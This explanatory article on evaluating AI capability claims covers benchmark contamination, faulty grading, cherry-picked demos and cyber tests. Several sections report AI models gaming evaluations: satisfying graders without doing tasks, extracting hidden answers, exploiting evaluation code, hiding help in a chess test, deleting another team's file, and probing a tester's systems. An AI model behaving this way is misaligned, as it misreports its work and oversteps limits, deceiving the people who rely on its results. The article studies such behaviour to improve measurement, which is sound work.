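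Press is right that public data alone doesn't ruin a benchmark. The fixes were on GitHub before SWE-bench existed, and the early models failed anyway. But his argument concerns those early models. The models OpenAI questioned were years newer and could recite some of the fixes.

### The trouble with SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. OpenAI had checked it for contamination and found fewer and milder cases there, and no model could recite a complete fix. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced that it would use the benchmark to track progress.

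The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputed it, reporting an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was overly lenient tests. One task had a test that required the wrong answer, because the benchmark had copied a mistake that the project's programmers later fixed. In June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index because some models were copying fixes from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

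In July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

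Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI published a repaired version in October. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes 404 hours of work by 23 engineers. When an engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original tried to solve the task from the new text, and the team kept the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests. They repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the original set. The

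share of tasks that were broken can't be read from that figure, because for 223 of the repaired tasks they changed only files used in grading.

On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. Many earlier failures were evidently caused by flaws in the benchmark, so the old scores understated what these models could do. The new scores may slightly overstate Opus 5's ability, because Dan and colleagues looked for bad tasks partly by studying its failures and those of GPT-5.6. They also cut off internet access during the test so that models couldn't look up fixes, but a model could still reproduce a fix it had seen in training. Although the top scores are close to 100%, the benchmark can still separate weaker models, and on a harder subset of 51 tasks the systems scored from 52.9% to 98.0%.

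### Grok 4.5 and Soofi S

Two developers disclosed contamination of their own models in July 2026. The first was Cursor, which makes a coding tool and had trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI. In a footnote, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the model has an advantage on CursorBench, the company's own test, because an old copy of Cursor's codebase was accidentally included in the training data. Cursor said the exact effect was unclear, left the score out and removed the data for future models.

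The footnote mentions the codebase but not the test questions. If the questions are about that code, keeping them secret would not have helped, which was also the problem with the private genetics test. Readers could also miss the warning. The caption in another version of the announcement, Cursor's *Grok 4.5*, lists CursorBench among the model's results. Cursor was updating the benchmark at the time and later reported 48.6% for Grok 4.7 on CursorBench 4.1.

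The other model was Soofi S, a German and English model from a publicly funded German consortium. Its developers had deliberately trained it on reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks. The science test GPQA has no practice questions, but its only file has the default label "train". The developers' software selected files by label, so it took the real test questions, reworded them and translated them into German.

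Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) admit in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that their monitoring gave no warning of the leaked questions. The model's score on the hardest GPQA questions rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% during the later part of training. Its score on a coding test rose by 18.3 points over the same period, so an 11-point gain looked normal. Nobody can say how many of the 11 points came from the leaked questions.

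Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores, recalculated their averages without them and released a corrected dataset. They found that three more benchmarks had leaked in the same way, but they had not reported scores on those. They now check each file against a list based on the benchmark's original publication, which would have prevented the mistake. They also screen for text overlap, which probably would not have caught it because such filters perform badly on reworded questions.

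Outsiders found the leak by reading the training data, which the consortium had published. Cursor's training data is private, so customers know about the old codebase only because Cursor told them.

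## Checking the grading and looking for cheating

A model that has never seen a question can still get the wrong mark for its answer. Graders sometimes accept bad work, as the lenient tests in SWE-bench Pro did, and sometimes reject good work, as the narrow ones in SWE-bench Verified did. The effect on the score is

measured score = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × a

where p is the share of tasks the model really solved, r is the share of good answers the grader rejects and a is the share of bad answers it accepts. Suppose a grader rejects 5% of good answers and accepts 10% of bad ones. A model that solves 20% of the tasks will score 27%, and a model that solves 90% will score 86.5%. The same grader makes the weak model look better and the strong one look worse.

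AI judges grade work that no simple program can check, such as a research report. They often favour longer answers, the answer they read first, or their own writing, as in Epoch AI's trial. Testers can catch a preference for the first answer by showing the judge each pair in both orders. To catch the other preferences, a person usually has to grade some of the same answers.

### When the model exploits the test

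Grading errors get worse when a model looks for them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, divides cheating in evaluations into two kinds. In the first, the model finds the solution during the test, perhaps on the internet or in a file someone left behind. In the second, it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task. A solution the tester didn't intend can make the score meaningless. NIST, the centre's parent agency, explains that for measurement it doesn't matter whether the model broke a stated rule or understood that it was cheating.

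In late 2025 CAISI used an AI tool to search its old test records for cheating, and people checked each case of successful cheating. Of the 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks CAISI ran, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug. Removing those five passes would lower its score by 1 point. Cheating mattered more on a set of 15 hacking tasks, where several models produced the required effect on a server without using the flaw they were supposed to exploit. CAISI concluded that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks but that attempts were much more common.

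Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that all five models it had checked for cheating in its hacking tests had attempted it. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives the rates as 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The gap between the first two is seven runs out of 475, which could easily be chance. These rates count attempts, so they don't show how much any score was inflated. AISI says in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that its staff read the transcripts behind all its published results and that, as far as they know, no cheating got through.

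The rate can be far higher on other tasks. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a METR report in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one benchmark. Researchers have also provoked cheating with tasks that are impossible to do honestly, but *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that hard, realistic tasks are enough to provoke it.

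### Sakana's hundredfold speedup

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on Nvidia's chips. Sakana reported that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary ones in PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building AI models.

People on X soon tried the system. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one of them got a threefold slowdown. Another, quoted by Import AI (2025), found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code. In a number of cases, this let it avoid the check for correct answers, and a kernel that doesn't have to produce the right answer can be extremely fast.

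Sakana admitted the problem within days. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company apologized to readers, said the system had found other exploits too, and promised to revise the paper and its results. It had also strengthened the evaluation code to close many of the loopholes.

Sakana had run its benchmark twice and got wildly different results, a warning sign that Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, noted. A simple calculation can also expose an impossible speedup. If a kernel has to read 10 gigabytes from a memory that delivers 2,000 gigabytes a second, it needs at least 5 milliseconds, so a reported time of half a millisecond means it skipped some of the work. *KernelBench v0.1*, Scaling Intelligence Lab's revision of a Stanford benchmark for this kind of programming, now includes stronger tests, along with guidance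 on checking whether a claimed speedup makes sense.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, publishes the best-known time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which has the form

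chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

The longest tasks have a large effect on h. Imagine that a model succeeds in nine of ten runs on one-hour tasks, and that the only other data are ten runs on 16-hour tasks. The curve then gives these horizons:

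| Successes in ten 16-hour runs | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 hours |
| 6 | 30 hours |
| 7 | 91 hours |
| 8 | About 1,800 hours |

Four more successes raise the estimate from a working day to most of a working year, because the curve becomes so flat that it doesn't reach 50% until task lengths far beyond any the model attempted. METR has many more tasks than this example, but long ones are scarce. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind its original calculations mostly took people eight hours or less. METR then expanded the set, but in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were still unreliable.

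METR also mentions that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. This problem is separate from cheating, and it means that a time horizon depends partly on how strict the grading is.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with such runs:

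| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The first result puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The last is nearly seven working weeks. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't consider any of the three results a robust measurement.

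METR still had to decide whether Sol was dangerously capable. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That seems reasonable, since a jump from around ten hours to 270 would probably have shown up elsewhere. But the conclusion therefore depends less on METR's own test than on OpenAI's scores, which cheating could also have affected.

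### Comparing models' cheating rates

A buyer might prefer models that cheat less. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

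| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be chance, but the order near the top is less certain. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a 4% cheating rate, so a single scenario could account for most of the gap between Astra and the two Claude models. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Faisal describes Astra as cheating in 0.8% of scenarios, which is impossible because one scenario out of 25 is already 4%.

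These rates also can't be used to correct a benchmark score. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. Gray Swan counts this as reward hacking, and a company would want to know about it, but it differs from faking the answer to a test question. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's models had higher rates than Anthropic's, the reverse of the order here. The two groups tested different generations of models on different tasks, so both could be right.

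Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment that told Astra it was being tested on "your ability to play chess". Astra used a chess program in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed the help in its final answer. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out such help. Astra played five games without the program and lost. Five games is a small sample, but the change is too large to dismiss. Whether the first 20 games show cheating or a misunderstanding, a claim that Astra plays chess at that level without help would be false.

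METR worries that a future model with much less visible misbehaviour could have learned to avoid detection. Gray Swan has a commercial interest, since it sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for its public tests itself.

### Checking a suspicious score

A tester who suspects cheating should start with the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. Reading a random sample of successful runs shows how common cheating is. If 5% of successes involved cheating, a tester who read 60 of them would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Reading every success on the longest tasks also makes sense, because a few cheats there can change a time horizon completely.

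Asking the model whether it cheated is much less useful. Models didn't reliably admit cheating when AISI asked them about it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. An AI monitor can search more transcripts than people can read, but it will miss some cases, so AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how good these monitors are. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, tested several ways of detecting cheating on programming problems and compared the results with human review. An AI judge worked very well in clear cases, and extra hidden tests added little. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that AI judges and human inspectors can both be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes whose use a program can detect. The two findings are compatible,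 because the AI judge did well in clear cases and the ambiguous cases are the hard ones. Planted loopholes give a dependable count of cheating, but only of cheating that uses the loopholes the tester thought to plant.

Once testers know about a loophole, they should close it and rerun the test. NIST cites Scale AI, which caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked the site that hosted many of the answers, performance fell by about 15%. Part of a drop like this can come from blocking honest work, because agents may need the internet for ordinary reasons. CAISI, for example, left internet access on during SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install software.

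People should also grade a random subset of the answers, including some that the automatic grader rejected. Say a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, or 80%. Reviewers check 50 of the passes and find five bad answers, then check 50 of the failures and find ten good ones. That suggests about 40 false passes and 20 false failures in all, so the corrected score is 380 out of 500, or 76%. The standard error is still more than 3 percentage points, and most of it comes from the passes, so any extra reviewing time should go to checking more passes.

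### What to do with the cheating runs

The right way to score runs in which a model cheats depends on what the score is for. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 60 without cheating, fails 20 and cheats on the other 20. Its score is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 75% if the tester leaves those runs out.

METR's usual rule is the best of these for a customer, because someone who asks for a working program and gets one that passes the tests without working has not received what they asked for. Counting the cheats as successes would also penalize models that follow the intent of the instructions, as NIST points out.

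The same rule can be dangerous in a safety test. A model that cheated may never have seriously tried to solve the task honestly, so marking the run as a failure doesn't show that it lacked the ability. The cheating can even be evidence of a skill. When AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking task, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt failed, but it was the most important thing that happened in the run, and a tester who recorded only that the task was unsolved would have missed it.

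Leaving the runs out is neutral only if the model would have done as well on the missing tasks as on the rest. Models probably cheat more on tasks they find hard, so 75% is likely too high an estimate of honest performance.

The best solution is to report all the numbers, with 60% as the headline score and the 20 cheating runs listed separately. A customer can then rely on the 60%, while a safety team plans for the 80% until someone has fixed the flaws that allowed the cheating and rerun the 20 tasks.

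## Judging demonstrations and reports of single achievements

To make a demonstration, a company picks a task, films its system doing it and publishes the film, and nobody outside the company sees the failed attempts. Reports of single achievements, such as a solved mathematics problem or a large program built by AI agents, have the same weakness. By contrast, even a badly graded benchmark has a fixed list of tasks, so failures lower the score.

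A genuine success shows that the system can do the task with the help it had. This is evidence about what the system can do at its best, which may be all a safety team needs. But one chosen success is almost no evidence of how often the system succeeds, which is what a customer wants to know.

### How many tries a good film needs

If a system succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, then

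chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an agent succeeds in booking a complicated trip 5% of the time. The chance that it fails 60 times in a row is 0.95^60, or about 5%, so a company that films 60 tries has about a 95% chance of recording at least one success. On average 57 of the 60 tries will fail, but a video of one success will look just like a video of an agent that always succeeds.

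| Success rate per try | Tries needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Showing only a successful attempt can make a 5% success rate look like 100%. Publishing only the best of several benchmark runs is the same kind of selection, but it usually adds only a few points to the score.

Selective reporting can also make a success look cheap. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. The run that found it cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000. They warn that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". Quoting only the $50 makes the search look about 400 times cheaper than it was, although the other runs also produced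 several dozen lesser findings.

Even an honest report that a system succeeded on its first try is weak evidence of reliability, because a system with a 5% success rate will do that one time in 20. Ten successes in ten tries that were announced beforehand would be far better evidence, because a system would need a success rate of at least 74% to have even a 5% chance of that result.

Editing makes selection easier still. If a system gets each of a demo's five steps right half the time, it will get through all five in one go about 3% of the time, so the company would need about 32 full tries on average. If the company can redo each step separately and join the good takes, it would need about ten short takes on average.

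### Six questions to ask

- Who chose the task, and did they choose it before or after seeing the result?
- How many attempts did the system make, including attempts at other tasks that the company dropped?
- What did the editors cut, shorten or speed up?
- What did people do? They may have written hints, picked the best of several outputs or repaired the instructions between attempts.
- What already existed, such as software libraries, worked examples or a published solution?
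- Can an outsider inspect the output, and run it if it is a program?

Companies seldom answer all six questions. When an answer is missing, the reader should assume the less impressive possibility until it is known, though the omission doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

### Gemini, Devin and the Erdős problems

In December 2023 Google promoted its new Gemini model with a video in which a person draws pictures and plays games at a table while Gemini seems to watch and chat aloud. A note under the video said that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. But Google told Bloomberg that it had made the demo by giving Gemini still frames from the footage and typed prompts, so there had been no live conversation.

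Google's companion post for developers, *How it's Made*, showed how much people had helped the model. In the video, Gemini recognizes rock, paper, scissors from silent hand movements, but in the post it gets pictures of all three gestures together and a hint that they are part of a game. The video was decent evidence that Gemini could interpret pictures, but it overclaimed everything else it seemed to show.

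In March 2024 the startup Cognition introduced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer, with a video of Devin working on a job from the freelance site Upwork. Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the job advertisement. The client had asked for instructions on running some image-recognition software on a rented Amazon server. Devin got the software running and wrote a report, but did not produce those instructions. Brown also noticed that some of the errors Devin fixed were in code it had written itself.

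Cognition published a success rate of 13.86% for Devin on a sample of SWE-bench tasks. Nobody outside Cognition knows how many freelance jobs it tried, but if those jobs were about as hard as the SWE-bench tasks, ten tries would have given the company a 78% chance of at least one success to film.

In October 2025 an OpenAI announcement wrongly presented existing solutions to math problems as new. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the wording changed. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then wrote that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

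On Bloom's site, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers. According to *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025), Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. Bloom was also impressed by the model's ability to search the literature, which is useful to mathematicians, so OpenAI had misdescribed a good result.

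OpenAI was more careful the next time. In May 2026, it announced that a model had disproved a belief mathematicians had held for nearly 80 years about an Erdős problem, and it published supporting remarks from several mathematicians alongside the result. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) notes that Bloom was one of them.

### Cursor's browser

On January 14, 2026, Cursor published an experiment in which hundreds of AI agents worked on one program at the same time. Lin wrote in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents had spent nearly a week "building a web browser from scratch" and produced over a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, posted that the browser "kind of works". Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that Truell's post got more than 6 million views. The headline of her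 Fortune article added "with no human help".

Cursor had put the code online. Two days later, a programmer who goes by embedding-shapes tried to compile it, or turn it into a working program, but the attempt failed with 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that the programmer then went back through the last 100 saved versions and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor had given no build instructions and had not pointed to a version that worked.

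Cursor soon fixed this. On January 19 the programmer Simon Willison followed newly added instructions and got a browser window. In a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) reported that Google's home page and his own blog were legible and mostly correct, with faults such as a huge plus sign near the search button. He took the faults as a sign that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine, which would have drawn the pages properly.

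Much of the rest came out in Willison's interview with Lin, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, and in Cursor's own follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*.

| Question | The announcement | Later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the task? | Cursor | Lin, who wanted something complex, well specified and easy to judge by eye |
| How many attempts? | One run of close to a week | Several runs, after earlier designs had failed |
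| What did editors change? | A short video of screenshots | In a live demo, pages were usable but slow |
| What did people do? | Designed the system and its prompts | Also rewrote the instructions between runs |
| What already existed? | "From scratch" | Libraries for graphics, text, page layout and JavaScript |
| Can outsiders inspect it? | Public code with no build instructions | Public code that Willison could run |

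The claim of "no human help" was true of each run, including the week-long one, but not of the whole project. Lin told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that nobody could steer the agents once they had started. People used what they learned from each run to change the instructions for the next. For instance, they found that agents told to implement the official web standards would spend time on obscure features.

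"From scratch" was an overclaim. The agents had used Taffy, an existing library that works out where things go on a page, which is a large part of a browser engine's job. They had also added an existing JavaScript engine while other agents were still writing one, and JavaScript was switched off at the time of the interview. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin attributed the use of existing libraries to the agents' instructions and said that the instructions for a later run listed the libraries they must not use.

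Lin also explained why some versions were broken. Demanding perfect code at every step had slowed the whole system down, so Cursor let agents save work with small errors that other agents would soon fix. That is a reasonable way to run an experiment, but it makes publishing one working version more important. The critic was right to complain, but the 34 errors don't show that the agents couldn't build a browser at all.

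The program's size was the least useful number. An outside developer, Medhurst, said in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* that two established browser projects do much more with about a million lines each. Later that month, embedding-shapes used a single agent to build a basic browser in three days, with 20,000 lines and no outside Rust libraries. Willison (2026) found in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it displayed his blog well. A talented programmer guided that agent throughout, so the comparison isn't like-for-like, but it does show that the million lines did not measure how hard the task was.

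Cursor did show that agents could work on one large program for a week without it becoming unworkable. The result surprised Willison, who had not expected a browser like this before 2029.

### Mythos Preview and Firefox

Anthropic's best-known figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from a test on Firefox. People often shorten it to "Mythos could exploit Firefox bugs 72% of the time". Critics, who also used Anthropic's own numbers, replied that the test had left out key defences and that nearly all the successes came from two bugs.

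In the test, described in Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes that the older Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the underlying flaws in the next version. The model had to use a crash to take full control of a test program that imitates the part of Firefox that handles web pages. The program lacked the browser's process sandbox, which stops a compromised page from reaching the rest of the computer, and several other protections. Mythos Preview took full control in 181 of 250 trials (72.4%), with five trials for each group of crashes.

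Almost every success used the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from. Anthropic therefore ran the test again without them. *Firefox 147*, an outside summary, gives the figures from the system card's charts:

| Model | Full control, all bugs | Full control, two bugs removed | Partial or full control, all bugs | Partial or full control, two bugs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 0% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 12.0% |
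| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | About 0% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 4.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |

The 250 trials were therefore closer to two questions asked many times than to 250 separate questions, so they can't support a general success rate for Firefox bugs.

But 4.4% isn't the model's true success rate either. Choosing the most promising bug was part of the task, and a human attacker would also go for the easiest one. It may be impossible for anyone to gain full control using some of the remaining crashes. The comparison between models is also fair. Opus 4.6 had the same two bugs available and the same defences were missing, yet it took full control in only 0.8% of trials.

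Anthropic disclosed all of this, but some of it less prominently. The system card mentions the missing sandbox and the two bugs in its main text. The blog post by Carlini and colleagues, which more people probably read, gives the 181 successes in the main text, mentions the missing defences only in a footnote and leaves out the two bugs.

The missing defences matter a great deal. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that one serious bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, because attackers must get past several layers of protection. Mozilla also saw the models repeatedly try to escape in a way that an earlier redesign had blocked. Still, Mozilla had fixed 271 Firefox bugs that Mythos Preview found, 180 of them rated high severity. This is strong evidence that the model can find flaws, although Mozilla credits its improved harness as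 well as better models, and doesn't usually build attacks to check whether a bug is exploitable.

Carlini and colleagues also report that the model once built a complete browser attack that got past the sandboxes. If so, the model can sometimes overcome the missing defences. Outsiders couldn't check the report at the time because publishing the unfixed flaws would have helped attackers. Anthropic published a cryptographic fingerprint of the document and promised to release the document after the flaws were fixed. Readers will then be able to use the fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic had the document in April, but until the release they can't use it to verify what the document contains.

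Anthropic also reports a better test of what the model can do against defences, an outside benchmark of 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine with the engine's own sandbox in place. Mythos Preview succeeded fully on 21, counting attempts with and without extra guidance. V8's sandbox is only one of Chrome's layers, but the result makes it unlikely that the Firefox score came entirely from a weak test.

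Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests instead of repeating the Firefox test. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking challenges. AISI also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. The model failed to finish a second simulation, an industrial site called Cooling Tower.

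No defenders were watching either network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

In May the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of the model had completed both simulations. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the company network and 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower. The rise from three successes to six on the company network could easily be chance. Even one success on Cooling Tower would have shown that the task was possible, so that result doesn't depend on comparing rates.

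Some readers believed Anthropic from the start. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos* that large technology and security companies were cooperating with Anthropic and that a false claim would quickly have backfired. This is a good argument that the model's skill was real, but it doesn't show whether the 72% figure applies to Firefox as people actually use it.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

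Single achievements are much easier to judge in mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that checks whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If a proof passes, the theorem holds, regardless of how many earlier attempts failed or who funded them. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the announced claim, but they can do so by reading the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

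Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that on September 8 OpenAI published a machine-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth.

The article and KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) both cover a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, but OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

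The checker can't show where a proof's main idea came from, because the proof is equally valid whether the idea came from a model, a colleague or a rumour. The source matters to the capability claim because finding the right approach to a famous problem and carrying out a known approach in 88 hours are different abilities, though both are remarkable. To tell which one the agents showed, an outsider would need their logs, the instructions OpenAI gave them and dated drafts from both sides.

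In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026) that they too had a great deal of help from AI, and that their proof also has a computer-checkable version. Dividing the credit between people and machines poses the same problem for this proof.

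Another OpenAI result got a more formal outside review. In October the company released a machine-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it in November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) and a Yam News report on the prize problems. But Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote in the committee's report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), that the earlier human work behind the proof had not received proper credit.

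The proof also covers only half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. Saying that "AI solved Yang–Mills" would therefore be an overclaim, even though every line of the proof is correct.

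## Telling a weak model from a weak test

Success in a single setup can show that a model is able to do a task, as when it produces a machine-checked proof. Failure rarely shows that the model is unable to do it, because testers try only a few of the setups that somebody might plausibly try, and another one might work.

A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the test is better at detecting that ability. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out some attack. A careless test would reveal the ability in 60% of the models that have it, and a careful one in 95%. If neither test gives false alarms, a success on either shows that the model can carry out the attack. A failure on the careless test lowers the expert's estimate only to 29%, while a failure on the careful one lowers it to 5%.

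A rule-out claim therefore needs evidence about the test as well as the model. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) listed adequate elicitation among the assumptions that developers should have to state and justify, but doubted that developers could yet justify many of them.

Claude Mythos Preview at first failed to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site. The AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial controls, because it had got stuck in the site's ordinary IT systems.

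### Getting the best out of a model

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites a 2023 estimate that elicitation could improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more computation. The estimate predates models that reason at length before answering, and nobody can convert it into points on a particular test. In more recent figures, the gain depends heavily on the method and the task.

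The easiest step is to find out why the model failed, mostly by reading the records of failed runs. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, advises testers to look for misread instructions, badly formatted answers and subtle refusals. Testers should also compare their early results with published scores, because a hosting company may be running the model with faulty settings.

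Even developers find such faults late. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (the same model with looser and stricter safeguards), Anthropic disclosed that tool errors had slightly affected its earlier biology tests of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had also replaced its harness for Terminal-Bench, a coding test, because the old one timed out 2.7 times as often at one effort setting.

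Grading can also hide an ability. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, just under the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, although the older Mythos Preview scored 0.81. The newer model wrote shorter answers and skipped small steps that earn points. Anthropic did not treat the drop as a real loss of ability.

A prompt that asked for every step might have recovered those points. But a tester who tries fifty prompts and keeps the best may end up with one that suits only those questions, which makes the score too high. The International Network therefore recommends using two to five questions for exploration, 70 to 80% of the test for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for one final measurement. On a 200-question test, that leaves about 50 questions for the final measurement, where a score of 35% has a standard error of 6.7 points. Careful prompting thus takes staff time and makes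 the final score less precise.

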